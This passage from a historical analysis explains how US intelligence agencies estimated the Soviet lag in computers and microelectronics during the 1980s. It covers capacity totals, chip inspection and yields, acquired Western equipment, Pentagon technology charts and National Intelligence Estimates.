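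The CIA judged that counting volume and quality would add several years to the American lead in minicomputers and memory chips, but it gave a definite figure only for mainframes. It added about four years to the seven or eight between first deliveries of American and Soviet mainframes, for a total lag of 11 or 12 years. The addition allowed for the number of machines, their quality and the performance ordinary users got for their money. It did not apply to priority users, because the agency believed Soviet factories were making enough Ryad-2 machines for them. The four-year figure was a judgment, and the agency did not explain how it arrived at it.

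### Adding up a country's computing power

To add up a country's computing power, an analyst has to measure large and small machines on one scale. The CIA wrote a 12-page memorandum on the subject, *Total Soviet Computing Power*, in September 1986, according to its *Princeton Collection* (2001), an index of declassified studies. One possible unit is the Cray-1 equivalent, the computing capacity of one Cray-1 supercomputer. A machine a hundredth as fast as a Cray-1 counts as 0.01 of a unit. Cray Research delivered seven supercomputers a year, for a total of about 60 by the end of 1984. They come to more than 60 units because the company's later models were faster than the Cray-1.

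A total of this kind is uncertain because it depends on how many machines of each model exist and how fast each one runs, and errors in the two multiply. For example, at five to ten a year from 1979 to 1984, Soviet factories would have built between 30 and 60 Elbrus-1s. The Soviet brochure rated the standard versions at between 1.5 million operations a second, with one processor, and 12 million, with ten. Together, the machines could therefore do between 45 million and 720 million operations a second, a sixteenfold range. The CIA had also not confirmed any of its 1985 speed figures for Ryad-2 computers by direct access to a machine, and thought they tended to be too high.

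This uncertainty affects any judgment of what a single export would be worth. If a supercomputer is a machine that can do 100 million operations a second, the speed promised for the Elbrus-2, importing one would have more than tripled the lower total for the Elbrus-1 but added only 14 per cent to the higher one.

### Why small machines do not add up to a large one

Even an accurate total of computing power can be misleading, because not all work divides easily among computers. If a thousand factories each need a payroll, a thousand small computers can prepare them at the same time, because no payroll depends on another. For work like this, the combined capacity of the machines is a fair measure of how much they can do.

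Weather forecasts and simulations of nuclear explosions are harder to divide among computers. The program divides space into cells and calculates what happens in each cell over a short step of time. Each result depends on conditions in the neighbouring cells, so at every step a computer working on one part of the problem has to wait for the latest results from the computers working on the parts next to it. Machines in different institutes, without fast connections, can hardly work this way. The problem may also be too large for a small machine's memory.

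Even with perfect connections, the part of a calculation that cannot be divided limits the gain from adding machines. Suppose a fraction s of the work has to be done in sequence and N machines share the rest equally. Together they finish 1/(s + (1 − s)/N) times as fast as one machine. At about 160,000 operations a second each, 625 of the small ES-1035 mainframes nominally add up to 100 million operations a second, as many as the Elbrus-2 was supposed to do. But if 5 per cent of a problem has to be done in sequence, the 625 machines will solve it only about 19 times as fast as one, at an effective speed of about 3 million operations a second.

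Soviet machines with several processors had the same problem. By the brochure's figures, ten processors in an Elbrus-1 did the work of eight. The CIA suspected that most customers got only one processor because Soviet programmers had not produced a general operating system that worked well with more than two. The PS-2000, a Soviet computer of the late 1970s, had between eight and 64 small processors working together. A Soviet article reported that it solved one modelling problem in half the time an ordinary minicomputer needed. The CIA found this more realistic than the extraordinary speeds the Soviet press had reported for the machine.

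For scientific work, the speed of the best single machine is therefore a useful check on an estimate of total computing power. *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Union, 1947-1991* (Haines and Leggett, 2001) reprints the key judgments of a May 1986 CIA study of Soviet supercomputing. The study found that the best Soviet scientific computers were at least 20 times slower than their Western counterparts. With as many of these machines as the United States had supercomputers, the Soviet Union would still have had at most 5 per cent of American supercomputing capacity. The CIA also judged that unrestricted access to Western supercomputer technology might halve the time the Soviet Union needed to develop its own.

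The May study also reported that Soviet weapon designers, unable to model a weapon properly on a computer, ran more tests, employed larger teams and took longer, and sometimes accepted a less reliable weapon. These substitutes had worked for re-entry vehicles, which carry warheads back through the atmosphere, but in other fields the shortage of computing had severely slowed designers down. A country with a small fraction of its rival's scientific computing could therefore stay much closer to it in some weapons than that fraction suggests.

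### Turning a share into years

To convert a share into a lag, an analyst asks when the leading country had as much computing as the follower has now. The relation is the same as for the performance of single machines. If American capacity doubles every D years, a lag of L years leaves the Soviet Union with a share s of the American total, where

2^(−L/D) = s

Taking logarithms to base 2 and rearranging gives

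L = D × log2(1/s)

The logarithm is the number of doublings that separate the two countries. A share of 10 per cent puts the Soviet Union 3.32 doublings behind, and a share of 1 per cent puts it 6.64 behind. If American capacity doubled every two years, these would be lags of 6.6 and 13.3 years. The two-year doubling time is only an assumption, and the lag changes in proportion to it.

| Soviet share of American capacity | Lag if capacity doubles every 18 months | Every 2 years | Every 3 years |
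|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 5.0 years | 6.6 years | 10.0 years |
| 1 per cent | 10.0 years | 13.3 years | 19.9 years |

The key judgments that Haines and Leggett reprint give some support for a doubling time of about two years. The May study put the Soviet lag in supercomputing at about ten years, and the best Soviet machines at a twentieth of Western speed or less. A factor of twenty is 4.3 doublings, so a ten-year lag corresponds to a doubling time of at most 2.3 years for the speed of the best machines. Total capacity probably doubled faster, because it also grows when customers buy more machines.

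Uncertainty about the Soviet total can affect the estimated lag as much as the doubling time does. If the leader's total is known and doubles every two years, a tenfold range in the follower's total makes the lag uncertain by 6.6 years. The CIA put Soviet microprocessor output at between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the non-communist total, which at that doubling time implies a lag of 19.9 years at the low end and 13.3 at the high end. Both lags are too long, since the first microprocessor was only 12 years old in 1983. Output must have doubled faster than every two years. The uncertainty may be smaller for a total of computing power, because some errors affect both countries. For example, analysts who overrated all mainframes relative to the Cray-1 would overstate both the American and Soviet totals, so the Soviet share would change less.

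Smaller errors distort the estimated lag much less. Missing half of all Soviet computers would make it only one doubling time too long, or two years on the same assumption. By the same calculation, importing a Cray-1 would have cut the lag by two years if the Soviet Union's existing scientific capacity equaled one Cray-1, but by only about three months if it equaled ten.

A lag calculated from total capacity already includes the slowness of the follower's machines as well as their small number. It is therefore better compared with the 11 or 12 years that the CIA gave for mainframes after allowing for quantity and quality, and adding it to the seven or eight years between first deliveries of mainframes would be a mistake. A lag of 11.5 years would mean that the Soviet Union had about 2 per cent of American mainframe capacity with a doubling time of two years, or about 10 per cent with a doubling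 time of three and a half years.

The formula works badly when growth has not been steady, as the figures for 1970 show. The value of American computer output was growing by about 20 per cent a year, doubling every 3.8 years. If the number of machines had always grown at that rate, a Soviet share of 5 per cent would have put the Soviet Union 16 years behind. American factories would have been making 800 computers a year in 1954, only a few years after the industry began. Output from a new industry usually grows much faster than that at first, so American factories probably reached that level after 1954, and the lag was shorter than 16 years.

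The same problem arises with personal computers. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, reported in the Gorbachev years that the Soviet Union had about 300,000 of them and the United States 30 million. If the American total doubled every two years, a Soviet total 1 per cent as large implies a lag of 13 years. That would place the Soviet Union level with the United States of the 1970s, when the American market was only beginning. An analyst with annual American figures can avoid assuming steady growth by looking up the year the United States passed 300,000.

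## Inspecting Soviet hardware and tracking acquired equipment

American analysts rarely got inside a Soviet computer factory, so most of the dates, speeds and production figures in their estimates came from indirect sources. According to Smith in *CIA's Analysis of Soviet Science and Technology*, they relied mainly on technical intelligence to answer questions about Soviet nuclear forces, because agents and ordinary reconnaissance were hard to use in a closed country. But a satellite photograph of an electronics plant shows the size of the building and nothing about the chips inside, so for computers analysts depended on visits, trade fairs, Soviet publications, émigrés and whatever hardware they could obtain.

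### Visits, fairs, catalogues and émigrés

In 1959 a delegation of American computer specialists went to see Soviet computers, and Willis Ware of RAND edited their report. Such visitors could question designers and watch a machine run, which was good evidence that Soviet engineers could build it but much weaker evidence about the industry as a whole, because the hosts chose what to show. Production was even harder to observe. The CIA's *Trends in the Electronics Industry of the USSR*, which covers output up to 1965, warned that its estimates were increasingly difficult to verify.

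Westerners could see new Soviet computers at trade fairs, but the exhibits were not always working machines. Soviet industry announced the ES-1036 mainframe in November 1981 and showed a scale model of it in Budapest in the spring of 1983. The Nairi-41 minicomputer on display in Leipzig that spring did not run. The CIA believed that the ES-1036 was in production by 1984, but analysts could not have learned from a scale model when production started.

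Soviet catalogues and technical journals covered far more products. The CIA used them to identify over 50 types of random-access memory chip and over 50 types of read-only memory, which holds fixed contents. But it was sometimes unclear from these publications what a product was. In 1977 Soviet authors described the K555 as a microprocessor, but a 1984 catalogue equated the K555 family with a Texas Instruments series that contained no microprocessor. The CIA kept the K555 in its list of 20 Soviet microprocessors but noted its doubt.

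The CIA had never confirmed the published specifications for the Ryad-2 mainframes on an actual machine and thought they were too high. The figures also varied between publications, sometimes greatly. An analyst who shared the agency's view could treat the ES-1065's rated speed of 3 million operations a second as an upper limit. An analyst who accepted it as the actual speed might match the computer with too recent an American model and underestimate the lag.

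Émigrés and Soviet scientists could provide unpublished information. The CIA based its estimate of five to ten Elbrus computers a year on scientists' comments and the size of the machine. But an informant may know only one institute, and an émigré's knowledge goes out of date after he leaves. Some reports were hearsay, such as a rumour among Soviet scientists around 1978 that an Elbrus would go on an aircraft carrier. Others were first-hand but ambiguous. When a Soviet official said that the electronics ministry had made exact replicas of Digital Equipment Corporation's minicomputers, the CIA could not tell whether he meant the 16-bit PDP-11 or the 32-bit VAX. Soviet factories had been copying the PDP-11 for years, but a replica of the VAX would have closed a gap that the CIA still listed.

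Analysts could sometimes infer more by combining clues. Soviet literature gave the PS-2000's word lengths as 12, 16 and 24 bits, all multiples of four, so the CIA reasoned that its designers had built it from chips that each handled two or four bits. The agency then judged the K589 to be the most likely chip, based on the computer's speed and date.

### What a chip reveals under a microscope

A chip is better evidence than a brochure because an engineer can measure it. After opening the package, the engineer photographs the circuit through a microscope and measures its narrowest lines. Narrower lines allow more transistors in the same area, so line width is a good guide to how advanced the manufacturing is. Removing the layers one at a time exposes the connections between transistors, and electrical tests measure the chip's speed and power consumption. If the layout matches an American chip's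 where the designer had many other choices, the Soviet team almost certainly copied it.

A sample of the K587, the four-bit processor that persuaded the CIA that Soviet engineers could produce their own designs, reached an American firm in 1978. The agency's earliest reference to the chip dates from the same year. The sample proves only that a factory had made the chip by then, so production may have started earlier.

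Most of the evidence pointed towards copying. According to a paper on Soviet acquisition of Western technology that the Pentagon issued in September 1985, most Soviet integrated circuits could be traced to a Western original. The KR580IK80A, for example, was a modified version of Intel's 8080A microprocessor, and its makers had worked the American part number into the Soviet one. The Pentagon did not name the organisation that had prepared the paper, but *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* (Gates, 1985) hinted that it was the CIA. Gates, the agency's deputy director for intelligence, told recipients that they might find the graphics and style familiar.

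The CIA found that Soviet engineers adapted American microprocessors to their own manufacturing processes instead of copying them exactly. They even used bit-slice designs in metal oxide semiconductor (MOS) chips, a combination that Western and Japanese firms avoided as inefficient. The agency saw this as another sign of weak fabrication.

Examining a chip cannot show its yield, production volume or cost. The sample on the bench is one that worked, and the factory may have thrown away one chip or fifty to get it. A simple model shows how much this can hide. If defects fall at random on a wafer, with an average of D per square centimetre, the share of chips of area A that have no defects is

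Y = e^(−AD)

An analyst who examined only working chips would not see how many a factory got from each wafer, and so would miss a growing lag in yield. If two factories made the same chip, with an area of a quarter of a square centimetre, 78 per cent of the chips would work at a factory with one defect per square centimetre and only 8 per cent at a factory with ten. The better factory would get more than nine times as many good chips from each wafer, although good chips from both would look the same under a microscope. If the next chip were twice as large, the yields would fall to 61 per cent and 0.7 per cent, and the better factory would get 90 times as many good chips per wafer.

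### Separate lags for design and production

In October 1981 the Director of Central Intelligence, William Casey, sent the Senate's intelligence committee the CIA's *Summary Report on Technology Transfer to Communist Countries* (1981). It put Soviet chip design about three years behind American design and Soviet production capability about nine years behind. An engineer examining samples of the best Soviet chips might have found a lag of about three years, while a customer who needed a large supply would have faced a lag closer to nine.

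The CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies* (1987) explained that the lag could not easily fall below three years because Soviet engineers needed at least that long to adapt an American chip and reach pilot production. The agency put the American lead in series production at three to four years at least. It reported that Soviet yields and quality were far below Western levels. It also cited an estimate that American processes and equipment would raise output from existing Soviet factory space more than tenfold, but did not show the calculation.

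Judged by first production, Soviet industry moved on to a new generation of memory chips before it could make the previous one efficiently. In 1987, according to the CIA, Soviet factories were starting series production of the 256-kilobit DRAM while still trying to improve low yields on the 64-kilobit one.

| Date of estimate | What the estimate covered | American or Western lead in years |
|---|---|---|
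| October 1981 | Chip design | about 3 |
| October 1981 | Production capability | about 9 |
| March 1985 | Microprocessors, mostly by first appearance | 4–6 |
| September 1985 | Microelectronics in general | 4–6, down from 10–12 in the mid-1970s |
| September 1987 | Adapting an American chip and reaching pilot production | more than 3 |
| September 1987 | Series production | at least 3–4 |

The 1987 figure of three or four years is a minimum, and a factory can start series production long before it matches the leader's yields and costs. The table therefore does not show that the lag in production fell from nine years in 1981 to three or four in 1987.

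For manufacturing equipment and materials, the agencies mostly described Soviet dependence on the West instead of estimating a lag in years. In 1981 the CIA judged that Western equipment and materials had been very important, and perhaps crucial, to Soviet chip-making. It saw little sign that the dependence was shrinking and expected it to last well into the late 1980s. Before 1980, Soviet buyers had imported hundreds of tons of electronics-grade silicon, the raw material for chips. Because the Soviet Union had to import both furnaces and silicon, it was probably further behind in making them than in making chips.

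Soviet weapons could contain newer chips than Soviet industry could make in quantity. In 1981 the CIA reported that Soviet weapon designers chose chips whose pins matched those of Western parts, so they could start with an imported chip and switch to a Soviet one when it became available. In 1987 it reported that they also used new Soviet chips still in prototype production, whereas American designers usually waited for full-scale production. A modern chip in a captured weapon would therefore be poor evidence of what Soviet factories could supply.

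### Three reports on acquired technology

The Senate report of 1981 was the first of three that used Soviet acquisitions of Western equipment as evidence. In April 1982 the CIA published an unclassified white paper on these acquisitions, which the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982) reprints. The Pentagon's paper of September 1985 updated the CIA paper.

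The white paper sorted the acquired chip-making equipment into the four steps of manufacture. Soviet buyers had obtained crystal pullers, which grow silicon crystals, and machines to slice the crystals into wafers and polish them. They had pattern generators to make the masks that carry a circuit's design. To build the circuits on the wafers, they had mask aligners, as well as diffusion furnaces and ion implanters, which add impurities to change the silicon's electrical properties. They also had equipment to cut up the wafers, connect the chips to their packages and test them. This coverage made the acquisitions more impressive, because equipment for only one step might have left a bottleneck elsewhere.

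According to the white paper that the Congressional Research Service reprints, all this equipment and know-how, if combined, could meet the Soviet military's entire need for high-quality microelectronics, or half of all Soviet needs. The condition matters because machines scattered among many plants, or still in their crates, do not make a production line. The corresponding table in a February draft, the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982), described equipment capable of meeting "practically all military requirements". The published version changed "practically all" to "all" but added the condition that the acquisitions be combined. Both versions describe potential capacity, and neither gives the number of chips the equipment produced.

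The 1985 update had a new source. In 1981 a KGB officer code-named Farewell had given the West detailed records of the Soviet programme for collecting technology. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Secrets Moved East* identifies him as Vladimir Vetrov. The records let Western analysts see the acquisitions from the Soviet side, and included results compiled for the Military-Industrial Commission (VPK), which coordinated Soviet weapons development.

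But the records came from officials who were reporting on their own success. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, a chapter of the 1987 report *Balancing the National Interest*, warned that these officials might have inflated it. The update that Gates sent out acknowledged that Soviet managers tended to exaggerate savings, but judged the VPK's figures conservative, partly because they probably left out savings on capital costs. The savings that were reported could still have been exaggerated.

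Requests for Western products are less open to this objection. According to the CIA's *Soviet Requirements for Western Technology*, the VPK ranked these requests by how badly a weapons programme needed the item and how many other programmes could use it. One request had a budget of up to 4.5 million rubles for an American machine that tested memory chips. Whether or not anyone obtained the machine, the request showed that Soviet industry lacked a good enough tester of its own. According to the account Gates circulated, the number of requirements was growing by about 15 per cent a year, which suggests that the need for Western technology was not shrinking.

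### From acquired machines to a shorter lag

The update listed more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chip-making equipment that the Soviet Union had acquired between the early 1970s and the early 1980s. According to the update, the Western lead in microelectronics fell from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in 1985, and this equipment accounted for much of the fall. The reasoning was that poor machines had held back Soviet factories, which could make chips closer to the Western standard once they had good machines for every step of manufacture.

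Soviet industry would have had to cover 16 years of Western progress in ten years to cut its lag from 11 years to five. That is possible for a follower that imports its equipment, because it does not have to repeat the leader's research. However, the other dates suggest that at least some of the fall in the estimated lag came from a change in what analysts were measuring.

A Soviet lag of 11 years in 1975 would put Soviet chips at the American level of 1964. Goodman's dates for the successful use of integrated circuits in medium-sized computers imply a lag of only about seven years in 1972–73. The earlier range also cannot describe microprocessors, because Intel made the first one in 1971. Intel introduced the 8080 in 1974, and the CIA had a 1978 reference to its Soviet counterpart, the K580, which implies a lag of about four years. By the late 1970s, the lag for this chip was already within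 the range estimated for 1985.

The two lags in the 1981 report show how much a change of measure could matter. The update did not specify which milestone its ranges for the mid-1970s and 1985 measured. If the earlier range described production capability and the later one described the first appearance of new chips, the lag would seem to have fallen by about six years even if Soviet industry had not gained on the West. The update is good evidence that Soviet factories obtained a great deal of modern equipment, but it does not reliably show how many years they gained from it.

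The number of machines is also hard to interpret. In one year of the early 1970s, Soviet buyers illegally acquired 99 diffusion furnaces, 30 crystal pullers, ten mask aligners and three testers for integrated circuits. A furnace and a tester each count as one piece, although a shortage of testers could delay a whole production line. The white paper reported hundreds of pieces, and the update reported more than 2,500 over much the same period. Much of that increase probably reflects what Western agencies had learned since 1982, so it does not show that acquisitions were speeding up.

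In 1981 the CIA admitted that it had limited intelligence on how the Soviet Union used the Western equipment it acquired, and that it had not yet assessed the effects of many known acquisitions. According to Soviet figures in the update that Gates sent out, military projects used about half of the 30,000 single items of hardware and about a fifth of the 400,000 documents collected in 1976–80. Those figures cover samples and blueprints for designers. Production machinery came mainly through a separate programme of illegal trade, for which the update gave no comparable rate of use.

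The National Academies panel concluded that intelligence agencies could rarely be fairly certain that Western civilian technology had contributed substantially to a Soviet military development. It believed that the Soviet Union was on average five to ten years behind in most technologies with both civilian and military uses, and that the gap was not closing. The panel covered many fields besides chips, so its estimate does not directly contradict the update's. But its view shows that well-informed people could look at the same collection records without concluding that the lag was shrinking.

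### The plated-wire plant in Yerevan

The Japanese-built memory factory in Yerevan is a useful test of the inference because analysts knew both its capacity and its early output. It was also a favourable case, because the buyers got a complete plant under a contract, with documentation that the CIA thought was sufficient to build duplicates. The factory had a higher rated output than the plated-wire plants in Japan. Someone who smuggled in separate machines would have had much less help from the makers.

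In its first 18 months, the plant made fewer than eight million bits, or less than one megabyte. That would not have filled the largest memory available for a single ES-1035, one of the smaller Ryad-2 mainframes. If a missile computer needed 100,000 bits, the plant could have supplied at most 80 such computers, enough for 26 missiles with three computers each. An analyst who inferred output from the imported equipment would have expected 180 million bits, more than 20 times what the plant made.

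The CIA's explanation, poor Soviet metals, fits its later report, in 1987, that a Soviet factory manager's main problem was securing reliable supplies of equipment, materials and labour, which American managers could largely take for granted. Imported machines did not solve that problem, and could make it worse if they needed purer materials than the old ones did.

One plant's first 18 months are too little evidence to judge how well Soviet industry used Western equipment in general. New factories often start slowly, and better metal might have raised output soon after. The plant also made plated wire rather than chips. But the National Academies panel noted a similar difficulty among American firms, which needed considerable time and care to reproduce a product at a foreign subsidiary even with full access to the process and equipment. A Soviet plant without that access would probably have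 needed longer.

The Yerevan purchase also shows that a country can acquire new equipment without getting closer to the leaders. The Japanese firm stopped making plated-wire memory in 1976, the year it handed over the factory. The plant could do little to reduce the Soviet lag in DRAM. It was more relevant to military and space systems, because plated wire resists radiation and keeps its contents without power. According to the CIA, nine of 17 computers on a list of those NASA used in space still had plated-wire main memories in 1982.

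The white paper that the Congressional Research Service reprints describes American grinding machines that the Soviet Union bought legally in the 1970s to make precision bearings for missile guidance. The missile designers would have needed only a few of these machines. Soviet factories could probably have made good enough bearings on their own machines, but only over a long period and by rejecting an abnormally large share.

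Chips were harder to copy, and the difficulty was growing. The update that Gates circulated warned that copying the next generation would require tracing hundreds of thousands of connections, understanding how they worked together and mastering more complex manufacturing steps. It therefore predicted that the microelectronics gap would widen. The National Academies panel also thought copying dense chips was generally unproductive, because success depended more on the manufacturing process than on anything visible in the finished chip.

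## Pentagon ratings and National Intelligence Estimates

Comparing dates, counting machines and inspecting hardware mostly produced estimates for particular products. Senior officials also wanted to know how the Soviet Union stood in a whole field, such as computing, and whether the American lead was growing or shrinking. Experts answered by combining whatever evidence they had into a single rating or a round number of years.

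### The chart of twenty technologies

Every year the Pentagon's head of research and engineering published a chart that compared the two countries in 20 basic technologies. It sorted them into three columns, for American superiority, equality and Soviet superiority, and used arrows to mark shifts in the balance. The CIA's *Two Variants of Unclassified Comparison of Soviet Union and the US* (1986), a short memorandum with two versions of the chart attached, notes that the intelligence agencies contributed to the ratings. The United States led in 15 of the 20 technologies, including computers and software, microelectronics, signal processing and robotics. The Soviet Union was equal or ahead in the other five (nuclear warheads, conventional warheads, directed energy, power sources and fluid dynamics).

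Most of the movement favoured the Soviet Union. Gannes reported in *The Soviet Lag in High-Tech Defense* (Fortune, November 1985) that it was catching up in six of the 20 technologies, and on the chart published in 1986 every arrow but one pointed towards equality. Gannes treated microelectronics and computing as the major exception. He put Soviet chip design at least a generation, or about five years, behind American design, and thought the Soviet Union was in danger of falling further behind.

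Three columns are a very coarse scale. A technology stays in the American column until the experts judge the two countries level, so the entry for computers would have been the same whether the lag was three years or 15. The arrows show the direction of change but not its speed, and even the direction can depend on whether the gap is measured in years or in performance. Suppose the Soviet lag falls from six years to five while the doubling time of American performance falls from three years to two. The Soviet Union is catching up in years, but American machines go from four times as powerful as Soviet ones to 5.7 times, so an expert comparing performance would draw the arrow the other way.

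The Pentagon warned that the chart showed only the overall average in each technology, not the standing of its parts. This mattered a great deal for computers and software, which shared one entry. In 1985 the CIA estimated Soviet lags ranging from about five years to 18 for products within that entry. The chart also covered only technologies that were "on the shelf" and ready for use, whether or not any weapon in service contained them.

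A separate Pentagon chart rated the technology in deployed weapons. Air Force Magazine's *A Comparison of Deployed Technology* (1991) reprints the 1990 version, which covered about 30 kinds of equipment, from tanks to training simulators. The United States was ahead in most of them, though the balance was shifting towards the Soviet Union in several. Computers had no separate entry, so any effect of the computer lag could appear only in the ratings for torpedoes, communications and other equipment that depended on computing.

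### What *Soviet Military Power* reported about computers

The 1990 chart came from *Soviet Military Power*, an illustrated public report that the Pentagon issued in nine editions between 1981 and 1990. It mainly covered Soviet weapons and forces, but it also made broad claims about technology. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Military Power* (1981), an article about the first edition, quotes its finding that in the 1970s the Soviet Union had "dramatically reduced the US lead in virtually every basic technology". The examples of fields where the United States was losing its lead were electro-optical sensors, guidance and navigation, underwater acoustics, optics and propulsion, and did not include computers or microelectronics.

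In the preface to the US Department of Defense's *Soviet Military Power* (1984), Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wrote that Soviet military research and Western technology had together "sharply eroded" the West's advantage in quality. *Soviet Military Power* (1985) stressed how much the United States still depended on that advantage, since the country did not try to match Soviet numbers. The department credited American superiority to innovation driven by competition, which Soviet industry lacked.

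*Soviet Military Power* (1986) gave the fullest account of computers. According to this edition, Soviet engineers understood the basic technology well and continued to take it from the West, but had trouble turning it into chips and computers. The products were unreliable and of poor quality, and software development had fundamental problems. The department added that new electronics reached military designers sooner in the Soviet Union than in the United States, because the Soviet economy served the military first.

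This account gave no lag in years. The same chapter did report that stolen documents on the American F-18 fighter had saved Soviet industry about five years in developing radar, but that figure does not measure the remaining lag. A team that was eight years behind and saved five might still be three years behind, or more if the Americans had advanced in the meantime.

The preface to *Soviet Military Power* (1987) described the American technological lead as "increasingly challenged". Readers had by then also seen the lead described as dramatically reduced and sharply eroded, but they could not tell from these phrases whether it was larger or smaller in 1987 than in 1981. The phrases also referred to military technology as a whole, so they did not contradict the unfavorable assessment of Soviet computers.

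### The estimate of 1983

National Intelligence Estimate 11-12-83 was a secret assessment of Soviet military technology. According to the summary volume that the CIA later released, U.S. intelligence agencies judged that Soviet technology was generally about five years behind the West's, but that the Soviet Union had narrowed the American lead in nearly all key technologies. They put the Soviet Union ahead of the rest of the world in chemical weapons and some areas of directed-energy research, but up to 15 years behind the United States in some vital areas of computing.

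The agencies estimated the Soviet lag in computer technologies at five to 15 years. The largest lags were in software, at ten years, and peripherals, at 15. The peripherals figure falls between the CIA's 1985 estimates for disks and tape drives, so it may have been a rough average of similar comparisons.

The agencies thought that the Soviet lag in microelectronics had fallen from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to perhaps three to five. They applied this range to microelectronics in general in one passage and to the introduction of advanced chips into military systems in another. These are different milestones, since Soviet designers put new chips into weapons before industry could supply them in quantity. The September 1985 update on acquired technology, issued less than two years after that estimate, put the lag at four to six years. The one-year increase is more likely to come from analysts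 rounding much the same evidence differently than from a real change in the lag.

The agencies defined an available technology as one that designers could put into a weapons development programme. Deployment typically took another five to 12 years. A completely new weapon took nine to 12 years, a modernised one with a few new subsystems at least five, and a minor upgrade less than five.

The definition greatly affects how old a weapon's technology looks. Suppose a technology became available in the West in 1978 and in the Soviet Union in 1983, a lag of five years. A Soviet weapon that used it would enter service between 1988 and 1995, 10 to 17 years after the technology became available in the West. An analyst who took a weapon deployed in 1995 as a sample of the best current Soviet technology would put the lag at 17 years instead of five. American weapons also took years to develop, so a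 fair comparison of deployed weapons has to allow for the delay on both sides.

The agencies reported that Soviet forces moved computer technology into deployed systems an average of six years faster than American forces did, because they modernised their weapons so often. Subtracting those six years from the Soviet lag in available technology gives a rough lag for computers in service. A 15-year lag becomes nine years, a ten-year lag becomes four, and a five-year lag becomes a Soviet lead of one year. This calculation is crude because six years was an average, and the summary does not explain how the agencies measured it. But it shows why they thought that frequent modernisation partly made up for the American lead.

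The agencies also included their own chart, with separate symbols for technologies in research and those available for use. They consulted American experts on microelectronics, computing, guidance and lasers, and relied on their own analysts for everything else. They warned that each rating combined many details, some analysed objectively and others only inferred.

### Whether the lead was growing or shrinking

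In March 1985, little more than a year after the estimate, the CIA judged that the American lead in computers was growing. The agencies' earlier finding that the lead had narrowed covered all military technologies, and they had warned in the same estimate that the Soviet Union might be falling further behind in computers. The two judgments are consistent, because the average lag can shrink while the lag in one field grows. For example, if the lag fell by one year in 18 fields and grew by two years in two others, the average over all 20 would fall by 0.7 years.

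The lag could shrink in chips while growing in computers partly because computers also need disks, tape drives and software, where the Soviet Union was furthest behind. The milestone used to measure the lag may also have mattered, because a few advanced chips are enough for a new missile but not for a computer industry.

Judgments about the trend were less certain than those about the lag itself. If two estimates made several years apart could each be wrong by two years, the change between them could be wrong by four. The agencies acknowledged that they did not fully understand the current standings or the rates of change, and that they had not studied future American advances. Their forecast that the overall gap would continue to narrow therefore rested partly on an assumption about American progress.

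Officials still drew the same distinction in 1988. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Red vs. Blue* (1988) reports that a panel broadly agreed that the Soviet Union had closed the gap in many military technologies but remained well behind in computers. John Thomas, a specialist on Soviet science at the Pentagon's technology security agency, placed Soviet computers in the third generation and American ones in the fourth and fifth. Kent Bankus, who worked for the Senate Armed Services Committee, thought that Soviet forces tended to field a new technology about ten years after American forces. That is twice the general lag in the 1983 estimate, but Bankus was describing when technologies were deployed, whereas the agencies had estimated when they became available.

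Thomas said that the Soviet computing centres he had visited looked very primitive, but that the military must have something better. If he was right, the CIA's 1985 estimates of the lag, which were based on civilian machines, overstated the military lag. But he gave no evidence for this, and seems to have inferred it from the military's priority in the Soviet economy.

### From slow computers to weaker weapons

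The 1983 estimate cautioned that a lag in a technology did not make the weapons that used it inadequate. Intercontinental missiles were the clearest example. Gannes reported that most Western defence analysts considered Soviet strategic nuclear weapons essentially as powerful and accurate as American ones, despite the poor state of Soviet computing.

Soviet design practice helped to make this possible. According to the Pentagon's 1986 edition, Soviet designers used standard components and proven methods from official handbooks, and introduced new technology in small steps. They aimed for a weapon that was good enough for its mission and that factories could build in large numbers. According to the 1983 estimate, they froze most of a weapon's critical technologies once development began, which kept the project on schedule but risked making the weapon obsolete. They partly offset this through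 regular improvements. Designers who worked this way needed a reliable supply of adequate computers more than the newest models.

Redundancy, like the three computers in each Soviet intercontinental missile, could make up for unreliable hardware. Suppose that each computer has a probability p of failing in flight, that failures are independent and that the missile needs two working computers, so that they can outvote a faulty third. The system then fails with probability

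3p²(1 − p) + p³

If p is 5 per cent, this comes to about 0.7 per cent, so three such computers together are more dependable than one computer with a failure rate of 1 per cent. But three computers weigh more and use more power than one, and they do not finish a calculation any sooner. Redundancy therefore helps a missile whose computer can already handle the guidance calculation, but not a system that needs more speed.

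The computer lag most affected systems that had to interpret a lot of data quickly. The agencies expected it to hamper Soviet missile defence, anti-submarine warfare, aircraft and command systems, and thought that weak signal processing would seriously impede defences against stealth aircraft. In anti-submarine warfare, a computer has to pick out the sound of a distant submarine from the noise of waves, sea creatures, merchant ships and polar ice. Faster computers would not have solved the whole problem, because the ocean limits how far away a submarine can be heard.

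The Pentagon's 1986 chart rated the Soviet Union level or ahead in directed energy and power sources, both of which a space-based laser needs. The CIA memorandum that accompanied the chart nevertheless concluded that the Soviet Union did not seem able to compete in developing a space-based defence, because it was so far behind in computers and sensors. Such a defence would need both to find incoming missiles and assign targets in time.

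The United States did not have enough computing for missile defence either. An American officer working on the programme told Gannes that the system would need tens of millions of lines of code and that a programmer wrote about ten lines a day. At 250 working days a year, 20 million lines would take 8,000 programmer-years. Even a lead of many years in software would therefore give the United States no military advantage in missile defence if it still could not build a working system.

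Computing was also becoming a larger part of conventional weapons. By Gannes's figures, computers and software made up about 2 per cent of the development and manufacturing work on the F-4 fighter in the 1960s, 26 per cent on the F-15 a decade later and 43 per cent on the F-18. A constant lag in computers would therefore have affected more of each new generation of aircraft. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet general staff, warned in 1984 that new Western technology could make conventional weapons at least ten times as effective. But the Soviet Union had cheaper responses than matching American electronics. Jonathan Alford of the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London pointed out that smoke could defeat a laser-guided missile.

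### The charge that the Pentagon inflated the threat

Critics accused the Pentagon of using *Soviet Military Power* to exaggerate Soviet strength. The department had a motive, since Weinberger wrote in the 1984 preface that an appreciation of the threat provided the rationale for the American defence programme. In March 1986 he sent the new edition to William Casey, the Director of Central Intelligence, and wrote that the series had made the public more aware of the Soviet threat and of the need for intelligence capabilities. He also thanked the CIA for its help, so agreement between the series and the agency's own papers is not independent confirmation.

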